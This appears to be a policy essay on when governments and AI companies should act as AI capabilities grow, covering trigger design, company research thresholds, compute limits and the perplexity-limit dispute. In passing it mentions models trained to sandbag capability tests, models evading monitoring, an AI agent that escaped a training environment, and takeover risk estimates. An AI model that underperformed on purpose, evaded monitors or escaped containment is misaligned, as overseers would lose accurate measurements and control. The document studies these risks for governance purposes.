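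Response time is also the easiest delay to shorten in advance. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly calls for public institutions that can evaluate advanced AI and track how its abilities change. In the toy model with a gap of four orders, cutting the response time from twelve months to three would mean the response is complete six months early instead of three months late.

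### Warnings from a forecast

A pure threshold model has no signal at 20%, because AI can do nothing important until it reaches the milestone. Its warning comes from forecasting when training runs will reach the milestone, which requires knowing how much effective compute it takes. If training runs were five orders of magnitude short and grew by one a year, the forecast would give five years of warning, far more than the task-fraction version provides.

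But nobody knows the requirement that precisely. Epoch AI's range for full automation covers eight orders of magnitude. If a government plans to act one order of magnitude below its best guess, and the guess is two orders too high, AI reaches the milestone one order before the government acts. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027 likewise gave anyone who believed it in June 2024 three and a half years of warning, but most people had little reason to rely on it because nothing they could observe at the time would have confirmed it.

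A gating ability can also make the observed signal misleading. In the earlier example where 60% of tasks needed continual learning, the share of tasks AI could do rose by only nine points over the first order of magnitude. Someone who extended that trend from 20% would have expected AI to take almost four years to reach 77.5%, when it would actually take one year. For this kind of takeoff, tests of the missing ability give better warning than the share of tasks, since they could show the ability improving before much work depends on it.

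### Why output and employment are late signals

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* warns that AI's economic effects may appear only long after AI has gained dangerous abilities. Firms need time to adopt AI, and output grows less than AI's abilities do when people or equipment remain a bottleneck. The first large effects may also occur inside AI companies. For example, Anthropic could develop its models twice as fast without any visible change in world output that year.

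The size of the AI industry adds to the delay. You and Bye put the generative AI market at about 0.1% of the world economy. Even if the market grew as fast as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did in early 2026, it would take more than a year to reach 1%. At that size, doubling within a year would add only one percentage point to world economic growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year.

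One of Davidson's measures is the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. A trigger set at 5% growth in a single year would have raised a false alarm in 2006, the last year world growth exceeded that level. A five-year average, which last exceeded 5% in 1974, is less prone to falsealarms but slower to respond. If growth jumped from 3% to 10% and stayed there, the average would not pass 5% until the second year. In the toy model with a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in less time than that.

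Employment also lags behind AI capabilities. A call centre that loses 20% of its staff every year through ordinary turnover can cut a fifth of its jobs in a year without dismissing anyone, so the cut would not appear in layoff statistics. An employer may instead keep people on until it trusts the AI, or move them to other work.

In the most extreme case Davidson describes, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power, so a trigger based on economic output never fires. Economic data are still useful for deciding when to help displaced workers, because in that case the economic effect is the problem itself. They are also harder for one company to manipulate than a benchmark.

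### What makes a good trigger

A trigger is a measured condition that obliges a company or government to act once met. With a single threshold, everyone can know beforehand what they have agreed to, but people may not confirm that AI has passed it until some time afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the concern that by the time people agree that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may already have reached more dangerous ones.

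Danger can also increase a lot when a test score increases only a little. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. A trigger set at 50% success on such a task would come far too late.

Tracking the share of tasks AI can do allows a response to start earlier, but people can dispute how to weight the tasks. In the small firm described at the start, the same AI could do 40%, 60% or 80% of the tasks depending on the weights. If a rule required action at 50%, the firm's lawyers would prefer to weight tasks by wages, because that gives the 40% figure and the firm would not have to act.

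Companies could also game the measure by training an AI to do badly on tests of AI research, so that it appears to be below the limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

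People may also get used to a rising task fraction. If AI's share of tasks increases by two or three percentage points every month, there is never an obvious time to act, and each month without a disaster makes the next increase seem less alarming. Acting at an early step, however, can give regulators practice and set a precedent for stricter action later.

The case for several triggers with safety margins follows from the delays. Suppose effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, auditors test at intervals of *i* years, and *a* and *r* are the delays for acceptance and response. The trigger then has to be at least this far below the dangerous level:

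$$\text{margin}=g\,(i+a+r)$$

With tests every three months, four months for acceptance and six for the response, the total delay is 13 months. At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, that requires a margin of 1.8 orders. If AI's share of tasks rises evenly from zero to 100% over a gap of four orders, the trigger should be no higher than 54% so that the response is complete before full automation. If AI doubles the growth rate, the margin becomes 3.7 orders and the trigger falls to 8%. With a gap of only one order, even the first automated tasks would come too late to serve as a trigger, so it has to rely on something observable before automation begins, such as the size of a planned training run. Measurement error makes the required margin larger.

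An early trigger causes more false alarms, so it makes sense to tie it to mild responses, such as reporting or an outside audit, and keep a pause for stronger evidence. Combining measures can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose each of three independent measures has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If a response requires at least two of them to agree, the chance of a miss falls to about 22% and the chance of a false alarm to about 3%.

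| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one chosen measure | 30% | 10% |
| Act if any of the three fires | 3% | 27% |
| Act if at least two fire | 22% | 3% |

A regulator could demand an audit when any of the three measures reaches its trigger level and limit development when two do. Real measures would be less independent than this scheme assumes, especially if the same company supplied the data for all three.

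### AI research thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows why a threshold's wording matters. The February 2026 version of its policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which it described as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that AI's abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 clarified the definition.

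The two readings differ greatly. Cotra's rough guess is that doubling overall progress requires researchers to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If the staff were right, the company had passed the easier reading more than six months before it announced that it had met the harder one.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI's abilities improve. He quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 10, in which the company says its decision reflects the models it expects to build and its "overall rate of progress", not the abilities of its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concludes with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

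Both statements can be true, and basing the decision on a forecast is a sensible way to create a safety margin. Waiting for a clear measurement could have taken much longer, because a new estimate with the same relative error as METR's estimate of 1.9x would have to reach about 2.5x before the low end of its interval passed 2x.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear than they would once have been. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, after what AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes as growing uncertainty about when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took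 effect in July and centres on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

Anthropic has also said that rules about releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with rules about the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce a policy framework on pace by mid-January. Anthropic met its threshold two months before the framework is due.

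OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) each have two levels for AI research.

| Level | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row |
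| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI labels the speed test for its "Critical" level a lagging indicator. If progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for three months, the company makes 15 months' worth of progress before it can confirm that it has met the condition. OpenAI intends the superhuman researcher as the earlier sign, but people would first have to agree that an AI qualifies. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is similarly hard to confirm early, because a company can measure faster progress only after it has happened.

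### Compute limits and lists of traits in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because companies plan their computing budgets before training starts, this trigger can take effect before the capability exists. It is therefore one of the few triggers that could still give some warning if the compute gap is narrow.

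A fixed limit becomes outdated because better software keeps reducing the FLOP needed for a given ability, a trend that Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* measures. If software progress is tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take only 10^23 two years later. A limit on effective compute would avoid this, but regulators would have to estimate each company's software efficiency, which is much harder to check than a count of operations. The Act instead lets the Commission change the limit and designate models that fall below it.

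California's SB-53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. 机器之心 reports that some of these models advanced the state of the art. If McCandlish's figures include all the training that the law counts, most of the year's Claude models fall below its threshold.

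Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill uses traits instead of a number, and would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the listed "precursor" traits. This adds a safety margin, because the ban would apply before anyone built a superintelligence. But the earlier a precursor appears in AI's development, the more likely it is that useful systems already have it. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

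A legal trigger also depends on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If three companies each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to test only one, the other two might be released without a completed test, even if the law defined dangerous ability well.

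### Pacing rules that start at a milestone

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 combine a milestone with gradual measures. They came after an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The group is confident that aggressive limits should begin around the Automated Coder milestone. Its members disagree about whether to begin sooner, but the group recommends trying milder versions immediately.

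| Option | Suggested rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | A stopgap; people could still make AI cheaper to run |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time at lower levels of ability |
| Older AI only | AI can help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
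| Risk limit | Each company stays below about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Relies on assessors' judgement |

Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to help with enforcement, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety work from work that makes AI more capable. A company that secretly used its safety allowance for capability work would pay for the computing power and then have to share the results with its competitors. The group suggests starting at 5%, a share small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

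The nine-month rule is attractive because nobody has to agree on where a dangerous threshold lies. It also becomes stricter automatically when progress speeds up. At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, a nine-month lag means AI researchers work with a model about 19 times behind the frontier in effective compute. If that rate doubles, the model is about 350 times behind. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast should also expect the rule to be less of a burden.

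The 1% limit is much less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is 42%. AI Futures Project assumes, for illustration, that going from AC to TED-AI at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation in the United States alone might reduce this to about 40%. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down, but it would also give them a reason to pressure the assessors. A hostile government could punish a particular company more easily with a risk limit than with a fixed compute share.

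The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped. By acting alone, the United States could therefore gain about a year at most, however early the warning came, while an international agreement might gain several. Preparation matters because this time is limited. The government could order a simple pause now with little setup, but fairer and cheaper measures require auditors who already have access to the companies. Since their November revision, Lifland and colleagues have called a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent".

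### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a series of limits based on a measurement that companies already make. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, and the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, is

$$\ln(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

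*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of an AI's intelligence comes from this first stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own perplexity figures in November to encourage a shared standard. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They might reach that point by developing a replacement for today's method, which is to monitor a model's written reasoning.

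He expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If this is a natural logarithm, the typical probability a model gives the right token rises only from 49.7% to 50.7% across that range. A limit in that range would require very precise and consistent measurement.

Different companies' measurements are not currently consistent. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 18, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem.

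A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

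Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese account of the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his examples, which use Anthropic's own capability scores for OpenAI's models.

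| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also have missed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's models were gaining about 15 points a year before their recent acceleration, and at that rate 22 points is about a year and a half of progress.

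Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company could change its training so that perplexity looks worse while the finished model is just as capable, with almost no drawback. If only pretraining counted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

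A perplexity limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights. Capability rose about half as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) among models built on equally good text predictors as among the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, particularly because a limit would encourage companies to work harder on everything else.

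Kaplan recommends tracking three other things alongside perplexity: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to use it. Kaplan's additions would measure the progress that perplexity misses. Outsiders would still depend on the companies for most of the data. They would also have to rely on judgement to assess the speed-up, which METR could estimate only within a wide range.

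Even with an agreed measure, most of the trigger would still have to be decided. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if a company broke it. An incident, rather than a score on an agreed scale, set off one response by OpenAI. The company says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that stopping had "a real competitive cost".
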